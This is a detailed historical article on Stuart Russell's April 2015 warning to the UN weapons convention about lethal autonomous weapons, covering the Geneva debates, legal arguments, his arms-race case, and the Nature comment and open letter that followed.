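# Stuart Russell's 2015 warning to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons

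## The UN talks on autonomous weapons before April 2015

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets, including people, without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that bans or limits particular kinds of arms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed the second round of these talks on 13 April 2015 and warned that an arms race in autonomous weapons would lead to cheap mass killing. By then governments had been debating the weapons for almost two years. They argued largely about the law and mostly assumed that the weapons would not exist for some time.

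### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause more suffering than any military purpose justifies, or that strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments invisible to X-rays, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations pressing for a ban on autonomous weapons, reported in its briefing *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots* that the convention had 120 member states by April 2015, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

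The parties include every major military power. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Campaigners still had a reason to hope. In 1995 the parties agreed a protocol against blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. Wareham (2014), the campaign's coordinator, noted in *Report on Activities* that speakers at the first meeting on LAWS repeatedly cited this protocol. Landmines and cluster munitions were less encouraging precedents. The parties worked on both within the CCW for years, but the treaties that ban them outright came out of separate negotiations among states willing to proceed without the holdouts.

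### Which weapons the talks were about

The usual definition of autonomous weapons predated the Geneva meetings. Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) described weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention" ("engage" here means attack). He noted that both the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch endorsed this wording.

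Heyns classified weapons by the human's role in an attack. The pilot of an armed drone is "in the loop" because he picks the target and fires, even if he is on another continent. A supervisor "on the loop" watches the machine and can override it, though Heyns questioned how useful that power is when the machine decides in nanoseconds and the supervisor cannot access the information behind the decision. With LAWS, a human still sets the goals and activates the weapon but is out of the loop for individual attacks. Piloted drones are therefore not LAWS. Human Rights Watch (2012) had criticised how states used these drones but did not include them in its call for a ban.

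Defences against missiles are a harder case, because some of them do fire by themselves. Phalanx and C-RAM, which shoot down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds, were already in service in Afghanistan by 2011. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a paper meant to provoke discussion within the British forces, justifies such systems on the grounds that no human could respond in time. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), an essay looking back on his part in the campaign, Russell sets them aside as autonomous but not lethal, since they aim at missiles and not at people. The French delegation had used the word "lethal" to make the same exclusion in 2014. According to Boulanin and Grip's account of that year's talks in *Humanitarian arms control*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that lethality depends on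 how a weapon is used and how vulnerable the victim is.

Britain meant something else again by "autonomous". For the Ministry of Defence an autonomous aircraft had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", with a grasp of its situation equal to a human's. Anything that merely followed rules, however complicated, was automated. On that reading no aircraft in service or in development anywhere was autonomous, and a British official could truthfully disown any plan for autonomous weapons while leaving open a good deal that other governments would have called by that name. The ministry later acknowledged that its definition differed from other states', according to Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. (Article 36 is a British campaign group, named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews.)

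The 2014 meeting ended without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. France and the United States thought it was too early to write one, Austria and Germany wanted one, and Sweden pointed out that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum with no obvious dividing point.

### The rules of war in dispute

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no rule about robots, so the debate was about whether a machine could follow the general rules and whether following them would be enough.

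Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. It also rules out weapons that by their nature cannot distinguish these from civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, so troops may not shoot an enemy who has surrendered. Commanders must also take precautions, such as checking that a target is what they think it is.

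Distinction looks at first like a recognition problem that better cameras and software might solve, but proportionality requires weighing a military gain against a number of dead civilians. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who chaired a group of academics opposed to the weapons, told the 2014 meeting that no one has a quantitative way to do this; the law relies on the judgement of an experienced commander. The British paper had taken a similar view three years earlier. According to the paper, letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and entirely legal if the system could be shown to apply the principles properly, but distinction and proportionality were likely to be "particularly problematic" for a machine.

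The talks also covered the Martens Clause, which was first adopted at the Hague peace conference of 1899 and is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it. Under it, people are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and the demands of the public conscience where no specific rule applies. Heyns told the 2014 meeting that autonomous weapons were exactly the kind of case the clause exists for. The US delegation answered that the clause only restates customary law and prohibits no weapon, and that the law cannot change every time public opinion does. The ICRC countered that the International Court of Justice had called the clause an effective means of dealing with fast-changing military technology. If the clause has legal force of its own, public revulsion at killing by machine counts against these weapons in law, even if they never make mistakes.

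Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether its use would break international law. Some lawyers thought these reviews were sufficient. Matthew Waxman of Columbia University, for example, called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. India wondered whether a procedure from a time when humans were central to every use of force was adequate for autonomous weapons. In Britain, moreover, a legal team within the Ministry of Defence conducts the reviews, and in 2015 the ICRC was still urging states without a review mechanism to set one up.

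### How the question reached Geneva

Human Rights Watch opened the public campaign in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, the first report on the subject by a non-governmental organisation to go into depth. It wanted a ban on development, production and use before the weapons existed. Heyns finished his own report on 9 April 2013, and two weeks later the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work in London. (In his 2022 essay Russell has the UN report prompting the one by Human Rights Watch. The order was the reverse, and Heyns cites *Losing Humanity* in a footnote.)

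Heyns asked for national moratoria and a high-level panel to work out an international policy, which was less than the campaigners wanted. He argued partly that control comes too late once a weapon exists and interests have grown up around it. Governments had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, he recalled, and had ruled out attack until its advantages became too tempting. He presented his case to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Twenty states responded, and several, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States, wanted the discussion moved to the CCW.

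France's disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was to chair the CCW's annual meeting that autumn, proposed a mandate. On 15 November 2013 the parties (117, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*) agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May. Invited specialists would brief the delegations and the chair would write a report on his own responsibility, but there would be no negotiations. Three such meetings took place, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before a more formal Group of Governmental Experts took over, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

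### The first meeting and the question of mistakes

More than 80 states came to Geneva on 13 May 2014 for UN talks on autonomous weapons. Five called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. No government said it was developing such weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their possible advantages.

Much of the argument was about accidents. Human Rights Watch had based its case on the claim that robots could not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, and had raised the possibility of a machine shooting a child with a toy gun. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disagreed in Geneva. He called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" because soldiers tire, panic and take revenge, and he argued that a well-designed machine might do better and save civilian lives. He opposed a ban as premature but supported a moratorium, and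 he wanted nothing deployed that could not comply with the law. Sharkey replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for machines to tell fighters from civilians, and that nobody could predict how such weapons would behave against an enemy who adapts to them.

The objection that autonomous weapons hit the wrong people loses force as the weapons improve, and Marco Sassòli, a lawyer at the University of Geneva, told delegates to assume that computers would one day be able to tell the right targets from the wrong ones. Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a machine should not take a human life however well it aims. But this moved the dispute from engineering to ethics, and the United States answered that weapons are tools and that responsibility stays with the people who deploy them.

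Some speakers considered dangers beyond a single attack. Pakistan warned of an "unchecked robotic arms race". Belarus said that a state that regarded every adult in an enemy country as a potential soldier could program the weapons to kill them all. Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy described swarms operating without human control and suggested limits on numbers and on devices smaller than a person. Speakers had thus raised several parts of the case Russell would make a year later, but over the four days nobody had combined them.

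Most delegations could agree on the phrase "meaningful human control", which meant that a person must keep real control over each decision to attack. Austria, France, Germany and Britain were among those that spoke in favour of such control. The United States preferred its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can include decisions made long before an attack, such as at the design stage. India also hesitated. The phrase surely appealed partly because it left open what such control required. Germany asked what it meant, and Waxman warned that a strict reading could cast doubt on many weapons already in service. A year later, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a statement to the April meeting, still asked states to work out which controls they needed, in which situations, and whether at the stage of programming, deployment or targeting.

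According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the parties agreed in November 2014 to meet again for up to five days from 13 April 2015, with the German ambassador Michael Biontino as chair. Russia had expressed serious doubt about continuing the talks at all.

### How soon people expected the weapons

Russell wrote in 2022 that the arms control community, including Human Rights Watch and twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners, had "insisted" that autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. He drew too sharp a contrast between this estimate and the views of the British Ministry of Defence, which thought some autonomy was "probably achievable now", and his own colleagues in robotics, who said "18 months, tops".

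In November 2012, Human Rights Watch gave a forecast of 20 to 30 years for sophisticated autonomous weapons, citing "many experts", and added that some of them thought cruder versions could arrive in years rather than decades. Twenty Nobel Peace laureates, fourteen people and six organisations, issued a statement on 12 May 2014, the day before the first UN meeting on the weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The text, which the Irish group Afri published as *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, cites "some experts" who predict 20 to 30 years and others who say it could be sooner.

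The British sentence is also more limited when read in full. The ministry's writers were referring to "easily distinguished targets in low clutter environments", and cited experience with Brimstone and ALARM, missiles that home in on armoured vehicles and on radar transmitters. They expected that experience to be of little help in a crowded city. They thought judgements of distinction and proportionality would probably need artificial intelligence, which most estimates they knew of put between five and fifteen years away. They also said that Britain had no intention of building weapons that fire without human intervention, and that their paper did not represent a consensus. Russell names no one and gives no date for the 18-month figure.

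These people were mostly predicting different things. A weapon that can find a tank in an empty desert is much easier to build than one that can fight lawfully in a street full of civilians. Someone thinking only of the second kind could honestly say in 2014 that there was plenty of time, but an attacker might use the first kind without waiting for the second.

### How Russell came into the debate

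Russell was best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. It was first published in 1995, and a large share of the field's students learned the subject from it. He had also spent more than a decade working on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, looking for ways to detect secret nuclear explosions, and he sat on Human Rights Watch's committee for Northern California.

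In a 2022 essay, Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013 to ask him to support a new campaign against killer robots. The request puzzled him because the organisation had spent decades investigating atrocities by human beings. He replied that computer scientists might begin with a professional code of conduct that included a rule something like "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans". He later came to see the emphasis on accidental targeting as a "strategic mistake", but the essay does not say when he changed his mind.

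Russell was invited to Geneva as a technical expert. The campaign's briefing for April 2015 listed him for the session on the state of the technology, due to open on the Monday afternoon. It gave his subject as increasingly autonomous functions and their use in weapons, now and in the future.

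## What Russell told the states on 13 April 2015

Russell spoke on the first afternoon of the week, in a three-hour session on technical issues. He shared the panel with Andrea Omicini, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Wareham counted 90 states at the meeting, and Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, counted 88.

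The people who wrote about Russell's talk that spring reported only parts of it. Mark Gubrud quoted him at most length, in a blog post for The New Atlantis (2015). Gubrud attended for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the academics' group that Noel Sharkey chaired, so he was a campaigner writing about an ally. Welsh (2015), in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'*, reported a few of the claims, and Wareham summarised Russell's answers to questions. Russell's own account is much fuller and includes details that none of the others reported, such as the chess example, but he wrote it in 2022, after giving dozens of talks on the subject.

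### Autonomy and the chess program

Russell recalled that he had three jobs in Geneva: to clear up confusion about the word "autonomy", to judge whether the weapons could be built, and to weigh their merits. To explain autonomy, he compared the weapons to a chess program. People write the program and press "start", but it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and it works out which piece to move and which enemy piece to take. An autonomous weapon chooses targets in the same sense, which requires neither self-awareness nor malice. Its choices depend on what its camera detects after launch, which the person who launched it cannot know.

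Scharre reminded delegates that afternoon that the chess computer Deep Blue plays on its own although it is not self-aware. The panel agreed on this point. CNAS published his text as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

Russell told the delegates that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and should not hold up an agreement. He was right about the computing, but the states disagreed about the definition for the rest of the week. Israel's delegation argued on Wednesday that the weapons "will not actually be making decisions", because they operate as humans have designed and programmed them. The same reasoning would imply that the chess computer Deep Blue never chose a move. According to CNAS's *Postgame* (2015), some states counted many existing drones as LAWS, others counted only weapons that select and attack targets themselves, and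 others reserved the term for weapons with human-level cognition. Better computer science would not have settled the disagreement, because the definition determines whose weapons a treaty covers.

Scharre suggested asking, for each task, whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. He said that a toaster and a mine are both very simple machines but do very different things. The task that mattered in Geneva was choosing a specific target, regardless of how clever the machine was.

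Even with that test, some weapons are hard to classify. A month later, Russell discussed Israel's Harop in an interview for Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* The Harop is a loitering munition, which flies over an area until it finds a radar and then dives on it. "That seems to me to cross the line," he said. Yet in 2022 he left antimissile systems out of the category because they target missiles rather than people. The Harop doesn't target people either, though people may well be near the radar it hits.

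### The parts of a weapon

Russell argued that lethal autonomous weapons were feasible because their components already existed. His 2022 essay divides these components into four groups, and the witnesses recorded something about each.

| What the weapon needs | Recorded in April 2015 | Added by Russell in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A mobile platform | A film clip of small quadcopters from Vijay Kumar's laboratory; "super-human" flight control | Fixed-wing aircraft, self-driving vehicles and armed boats; quadcopters flying in formation through windows |
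| Perception | Recognition of faces and a thousand kinds of object at human level, within milliseconds | Software in self-driving cars that tracked people and vehicles; robots that mapped a neighbourhood or the inside of a building |
| Tactical decisions | Software that scheduled the quadcopters' joint building work | AI systems in multiplayer video games and self-driving cars |
| Lethality | The claim that even a small drone could kill a person | Weapons already on remotely piloted drones; Israel's Harpy 2 loitering munition |

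The witnesses differ slightly on what Russell said about machine perception. Gubrud reports that he claimed human-level performance on faces, while Welsh reports "superhuman" recognition of faces and of people's gait. Welsh also reports, though Gubrud does not, that Russell stressed that robots could not yet tell a combatant from a civilian. The thousand kinds of object were probably those of ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition at the time. A photograph is enough to recognize objects of those kinds, but it often doesn't show whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a shepherd or a soldier trying to surrender. So Russell had good evidence that a machine could find a person, which was all his argument needed, but none that it could find the people whom the law allows it to attack.

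His claim that the parts "would not be difficult to put together" is less well supported. He made it in 2022, the same year he reported his colleagues' estimate of "18 months, tops". Demonstrating each part in a laboratory does not show that the parts will work together outdoors, against an enemy.

Britain gave nearly the opposite assessment the next day. Its delegation said that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist", and read out ten questions that its targeting staff ask before approving a target. In the British view, a robot able to answer them would need programming beyond anything envisaged even for the future. Nothing in Russell's inventory could answer those questions. But a weapon is much easier to build if its owner does not care about the answers, and Britain offered no reason to think that such a weapon was far off. CNAS took a position between the two in its *Statement to the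 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015), saying that lethal, fully autonomous weapons did not exist "with a few isolated exceptions".

### Where the arms race ends

Delegates had spent most of their time on whether a machine could obey the law of war, which Russell told them was the wrong question. According to Gubrud in The New Atlantis, he criticised the whole discussion for considering only whether the next few weapons would be acceptable. He said states should ask "what is the end point of the arms race", and whether the human race would want to get there.

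The 2022 essay sets out the steps of this endpoint argument. A weapon with no human inside or operating it can be far smaller, cheaper and more agile than a tank or a soldier with a gun. Factories could eventually make such weapons in huge numbers, and their owner can use them all at once because nobody has to supervise each one. An arms race therefore leads to cheap weapons of mass destruction that can select their victims, which would be a disaster for the security of every state, including those that led at the start. Russell wrote that he deliberately appealed to national self-interest because he doubted that morality and honour would sway governments that did not trust one another to be moral or honourable.

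The argument holds even if the weapons make no mistakes. American and British delegates have generally contended that autonomy could protect civilians by making targeting more accurate. Russell replied in 2022 that this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each attack but makes attacks ten times as frequent, five times as many civilians die. A weapon that can recognise civilians well enough to spare them can also be used to target them. In the May 2015 interview, Russell imagined someone releasing a swarm of small autonomous weapons on a city with orders to kill every male in some age group.

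He also dismissed the hope that robot armies would fight each other without involving humans. He wrote that if wars could end that way, states could settle them by playing tiddlywinks.

Russell told the meeting that physics, not AI, would set the limits on autonomous weapons. This was a forecast, since he acknowledged that AI was still a limit in 2015. It is plausible because software improves faster than batteries do. But physics most restricts the weapons he was most worried about, small aircraft, which carry little energy and so cannot fly far or stay up for long.

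The weaker step in Russell's argument is his prediction of an arms race. No state at the meeting said that it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons. Scharre, who was also on the panel, nonetheless agreed that fear could drive a race, and thought that countries might want the weapons "simply due to the fear that others might develop them". They differed on where the race would lead. Scharre expected autonomous weapons to appear first under the sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace, because it is so difficult to tell combatants from civilians on the ground. Armies could compete over submarine-hunting drones for a long time without ever mass-producing small weapons against people. Russell made a good case that someone could build those small weapons cheaply, but gave less reason why a state that already has artillery would want to.

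According to Gubrud, Russell also asked whether humanity should begin by arming artificial intelligence, given the long-term concerns about controlling it. Russell did not include this argument in his 2022 account of the speech. The worry about control is separate from the worry about cheap mass killing, and China's delegation had raised it in Geneva that morning before Russell spoke, citing warnings by him and the physicist Stephen Hawking about "superintelligent" AI getting out of control.

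### A million weapons and one operator

Russell gave figures for the endpoint on other occasions. In May 2015 he estimated that an arms race could eventually bring the price down to about $10 a weapon. In 2022 he wrote that a regular shipping container could hold a million of them, and called the scenario speculative. At $10 each, a million weapons would cost about $10 million, less than one modern fighter aircraft.

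Russell did not show how he arrived at either number. If each weapon cost $1,000, a hundred times his estimate, a million would cost $1 billion. Many states could still afford that, but most armed groups could not. An error of that size would weaken the claim that almost anyone could have such an arsenal, but would leave the danger from governments roughly as he described it.

Russell calls autonomous weapons scalable because the number of people needed to operate them does not have to grow with the number of weapons. This is true whether a weapon costs $10 or $1,000, so the number of operators matters more than the price. If every remotely piloted drone needs one pilot, a million drones in the air at once need a million pilots. If each person can handle ten, the attacker still has to recruit, train and trust 100,000 people. Russell added in 2022 that a conflict could grow from ten deaths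 to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

A rule requiring human control would therefore limit how many people could be killed, as well as which killings were legal. If a person had to approve each attack and took one minute over it, a million approvals would take one person almost two years without sleep. Most delegations that favoured meaningful human control defended it on legal or moral grounds, but such control would also make the endpoint Russell described very hard to reach for anyone who obeyed the rule.

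### Sending three

In 2022 Russell argued that a weapon is in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car. He said the car must not make any mistakes, but a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is "perfectly adequate according to military standards", which he did not identify. An army worried about failure, he said, could send three weapons.

If each of three weapons fails with probability 0.2, and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so at least one succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time.

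But three copies of the same machine run the same software. Darren Ansell, who spoke in Geneva the day after Russell, listed ways such software can fail: missing requirements, incorrect algorithms, inadequate testing, use in unplanned situations, and vulnerability to cyberattack. Such a fault is likely to affect every copy. Suppose each weapon still works 80 per cent of the time, but in one case in ten a shared fault defeats all three, and the remaining failures are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then just under 90 per cent, and sending thirty would not raise it above 90. If all the failures are shared, three weapons are no more likely to succeed than one.

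Whether an 80 per cent success rate is adequate also depends on what a weapon does when it fails. If it drops harmlessly to the ground, sending more of them only costs money. If it attacks the wrong person, sending three instead of one raises the chance of at least one such attack from 20 per cent to 48.8 per cent (1 − 0.8³, again assuming independence). No army that takes the duty of distinction seriously could call that adequate, though an attacker who does not care whom he kills could. The 80 per cent claim therefore works better as a warning about such attackers than as a description of military standards in general.

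### Scharre's rules of the road

Scharre gave the delegates two reasons besides fear of rivals for wanting autonomous weapons, though he did not say the weapons were safe. The first was speed, which was why at least 30 countries already had supervised defences that could fire by themselves at incoming rockets and missiles. The second was unreliable communications, since an enemy can jam the link to an unmanned vehicle, and communication under the sea may be barely possible. Even so, he noted, a connection as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem would be enough for a human to approve targets as they appeared.

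His main worry was that opposing autonomous weapons might set each other off and cause what Scharre called a "flash war". Automated trading programs had interacted in this way on 6 May 2010, too fast for humans to intervene, and the US stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Governments were unlikely to show one another their algorithms, so he wanted them to agree on "rules of the road" for using autonomy in weapons.

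Gubrud, who had been making the flash-war argument for years, thought rules of the road were the wrong remedy. Speaking for ICRAC, he asked whether talks on such rules would amount to legalising the weapons, though he conceded that if states did field them, he would want those states to be talking. Rules of the road address accidents between two armies that would both rather avoid a war, but they would do little to protect a city from someone who launched a swarm on purpose, which was the case Russell described.

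### Where the governments stood

The United States wanted the meeting to focus on understanding the weapons before deciding on outcomes. Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, called it "premature" to determine where the talks should lead, and said that the Pentagon's directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS. Later in the week his delegation described them as a possible force multiplier and suggested that they might be useful in peacekeeping. On the Friday, however, it proposed that states agree in November on a document about how to review any new weapon. This would be an interim step and would not endorse LAWS. Israel was the only state in the opening debate to suggest benefits. It asked others to keep "an open mind" and argued that prudent use might improve compliance with the law. According to Wareham, only the United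 States and Israel said explicitly that they were keeping open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons.

Britain opposed a ban and considered existing law sufficient. It also said that it had no intention of developing the weapons and, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015), saw no "utility in a fully autonomous weapon system". France and Japan also said they had no plans to acquire such weapons, but they did not support a ban. Germany called the autonomous selection and attack of targets "a line that should not be crossed" (quoted in Acheson's *The ethics of action*, 2015), but it proposed transparency rather than a ban.

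China's position was less clear. In the opening debate it said that the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by such weapons was worrisome and that precautions were better than dealing with the aftermath. Two days later its delegation said that nobody knew what these future systems would look like, so it was too early to tell whether they would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Russell's endpoint argument suggests the latter. The classification could also matter for procedure, since the CCW deals with conventional weapons, and China asked on the last day whether it was the only forum for the subject.

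Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their calls for a ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them for the first time. Counting Egypt, which did not attend, the ban had eight supporters. Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka wanted prohibition to remain an option. None of the eight supporters was a leading military power, except perhaps Pakistan, and Article 36's *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems* noted that no clear group had emerged to lead the effort.

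Parts of Russell's argument came up again in the Thursday session on security. China asked about swarms attacking a country or a city "like insects". Iraq reported that Islamic State had obtained armed drones on the black market, and asked how anyone would keep autonomous weapons from terrorists.

### Questions and reception

In the question session, Russell urged states to act soon because AI was progressing rapidly. He said a ban would not hold back AI's beneficial uses. He added that inspectors should be able to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed for meaningful human control. That may be true if inspectors have access to the weapon, but states might not grant it. Scharre had just told the same audience that countries would probably not share their algorithms, and Russia said that Friday that commercial interests and competitive advantage would discourage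 openness.

Gubrud wrote that Russell had "scared the assembled diplomats out of their tailored pants". Russell remembered a more divided reaction, writing in 2022 that he was extremely popular afterwards with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. Cuba and Pakistan already wanted a ban, while Venezuela does not appear on Wareham's list of the 58 states that had spoken publicly on the subject. Russell suspected that the United States and Britain wanted to preserve their military superiority over enemies who might develop AI weapons. This fits the American statements fairly well. It seems to conflict with Britain's claim to see no use for the weapons, but that claim ruled out little under Britain's own definition of autonomy.

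ICRAC had also asked him where AI researchers stood. Russell answered that they were still forming a position on a ban, and that staying silent would put their field's reputation at risk.

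## The Nature comment and the open letter, May to August 2015

On 28 May 2015, six weeks after the Geneva meeting, Nature published Russell's comment *Take a stand on AI weapons*, one of four short pieces by researchers on the ethics of AI. Russell had appealed to the interests of states in Geneva, but in the comment he told AI and robotics researchers that they were obliged to take a position. Two months later, more than a thousand of them did so in an open letter.

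### The comment in Nature

Russell began by claiming that deployment was "feasible within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. As evidence, he cited the component technologies he had listed in Geneva. He added that self-driving car technology, combined with the tactical skill of a program called DQN, could support search-and-destroy missions in a city.

DQN, a program from Google's London AI company DeepMind, learned to play 49 Atari video games by trial and error from the pixels on the screen and the score. On many of them it played about as well as a professional games tester. But it practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, could start again whenever it lost, and did very badly at games that award points only after a long series of correct moves. A weapon searching a city would have no running score and could not start again after failing. DQN was good evidence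 that software could learn quick reactions, but not that it could plan a mission.

Russell cited two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as signs of what governments intended. Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA) aimed to make tiny rotorcraft fly unaided at speed through streets and buildings. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) aimed to let teams of aircraft carry out a strike while an enemy jammed their communications. In *Robots in war*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Russell (2016) added that DARPA had compared CODE's aircraft to wolves hunting in packs. He left out that DARPA put all the aircraft under one human supervisor. CODE still supports part of his case, because one supervisor for many aircraft already means fewer people per weapon. FLA was research on flight and had no weapon. The Pentagon evidently wanted abilities that LAWS would need,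 but that is weaker evidence of intent than a plan to build LAWS would be.

The comment contains two minor errors. The April meeting was the second under the CCW, not the third, and the Martens Clause dates from 1899, not 1977, when a protocol to the Geneva Conventions restated it.

Russell expected the arms race to end with "platforms deployed in the millions" that would leave people "utterly defenceless". Flying robots become more agile and harder to hit as they shrink, he wrote, and the need to carry a lethal charge, perhaps one gram of explosive, limits how small they can be. He gave no date for the deployment and did not say who would buy the robots. "Utterly" is too strong, since a robot that small cannot fly for long or get through a closed door.

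He ended by telling his colleagues that their professional societies should hold debates, have ethics committees study the arguments, publish position papers and let their members vote. He wrote that doing nothing was a vote for continued development. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), he had told the delegates in April that several associations were already moving towards votes.

### Who wrote the letter and what it asked for

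The open letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it in Buenos Aires at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter and checked the signatures. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that it had "helped organize" the letter. Reports give the date as 27 or 28 July because the press embargo ended on the afternoon of the 27th in Buenos Aires, when it was already the 28th in Sydney.

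The letter does not name its drafters. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, a critique for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, objected that readers could not tell who had written the letter and who had only signed it. The wording suggests that Russell wrote at least the first draft. The sentence about "years, not decades" and the description of autonomous weapons as a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, come almost unchanged from his Nature comment in May. The July letter changes the targets of his armed quadcopters from enemy combatants in a city to "people meeting certain pre-defined criteria", so the example is no longer limited to attacks on soldiers.

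The signatories argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would eventually become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no expensive or hard-to-get materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They would then reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories therefore wanted "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

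The letter's only demand was a ban, but it did not specify whether the ban should cover development, production or use, all of which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit. It also relied on the term "meaningful human control", although Russell had complained in Nature two months earlier that nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* called the letter "a breezy, 437-word document" and asked what exactly would be banned.

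### What the signatures can show

The letter had over 1,000 signatures at its launch. A day later Tegmark counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. In August 2015 Walsh cited more than 2,700 researchers. *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), a page the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later updated, lists 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others as of 15 January 2016, so about nine-tenths of those researchers had signed by August. Russell (2022) gave 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others.

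The signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, as well as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. Russell had used a DeepMind program as evidence that the weapons were feasible, and people at the company were now asking governments to ban them. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk attracted more press coverage, but neither was an AI researcher.

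Even 4,667 signatures cannot support the letter's statement that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons", because nobody recorded how many researchers read the letter and declined to sign. The statement may well have been true, but finding out would take a survey or the society votes Russell had asked for in May. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), the list of signatories, describes checks by email and sometimes direct contact. These checks help establish that a signature is genuine, but not which parts of the letter the person believed. Someone could want a ban and still doubt that the weapons were only years away.

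### From Kalashnikovs to weapons of mass destruction

Russell called autonomous weapons "weapons of mass destruction" in a World Economic Forum article in January 2016. The phrase does not appear in the Nature comment or the open letter.

| | Nature, May 2015 | Open letter, July 2015 | World Economic Forum, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Millions of weapons deployed | Mass production by all significant military powers, with no figure | A million weapons that a few people could acquire and program |
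| Main danger | People cannot defend themselves | The weapons spread to terrorists, dictators and warlords | A small group can kill on the scale of an army |
| Kalashnikovs | Not mentioned | A model for how the weapons will spread | A contrast, because each rifle needs a soldier |
| "Weapons of mass destruction" | No | No | Yes |

Russell was not the first to apply the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to autonomous weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro used it in the title of an essay supporting the open letter, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Scientific American published the essay in early August 2015, the week of the 70th anniversary of the atomic bombings of Japan.

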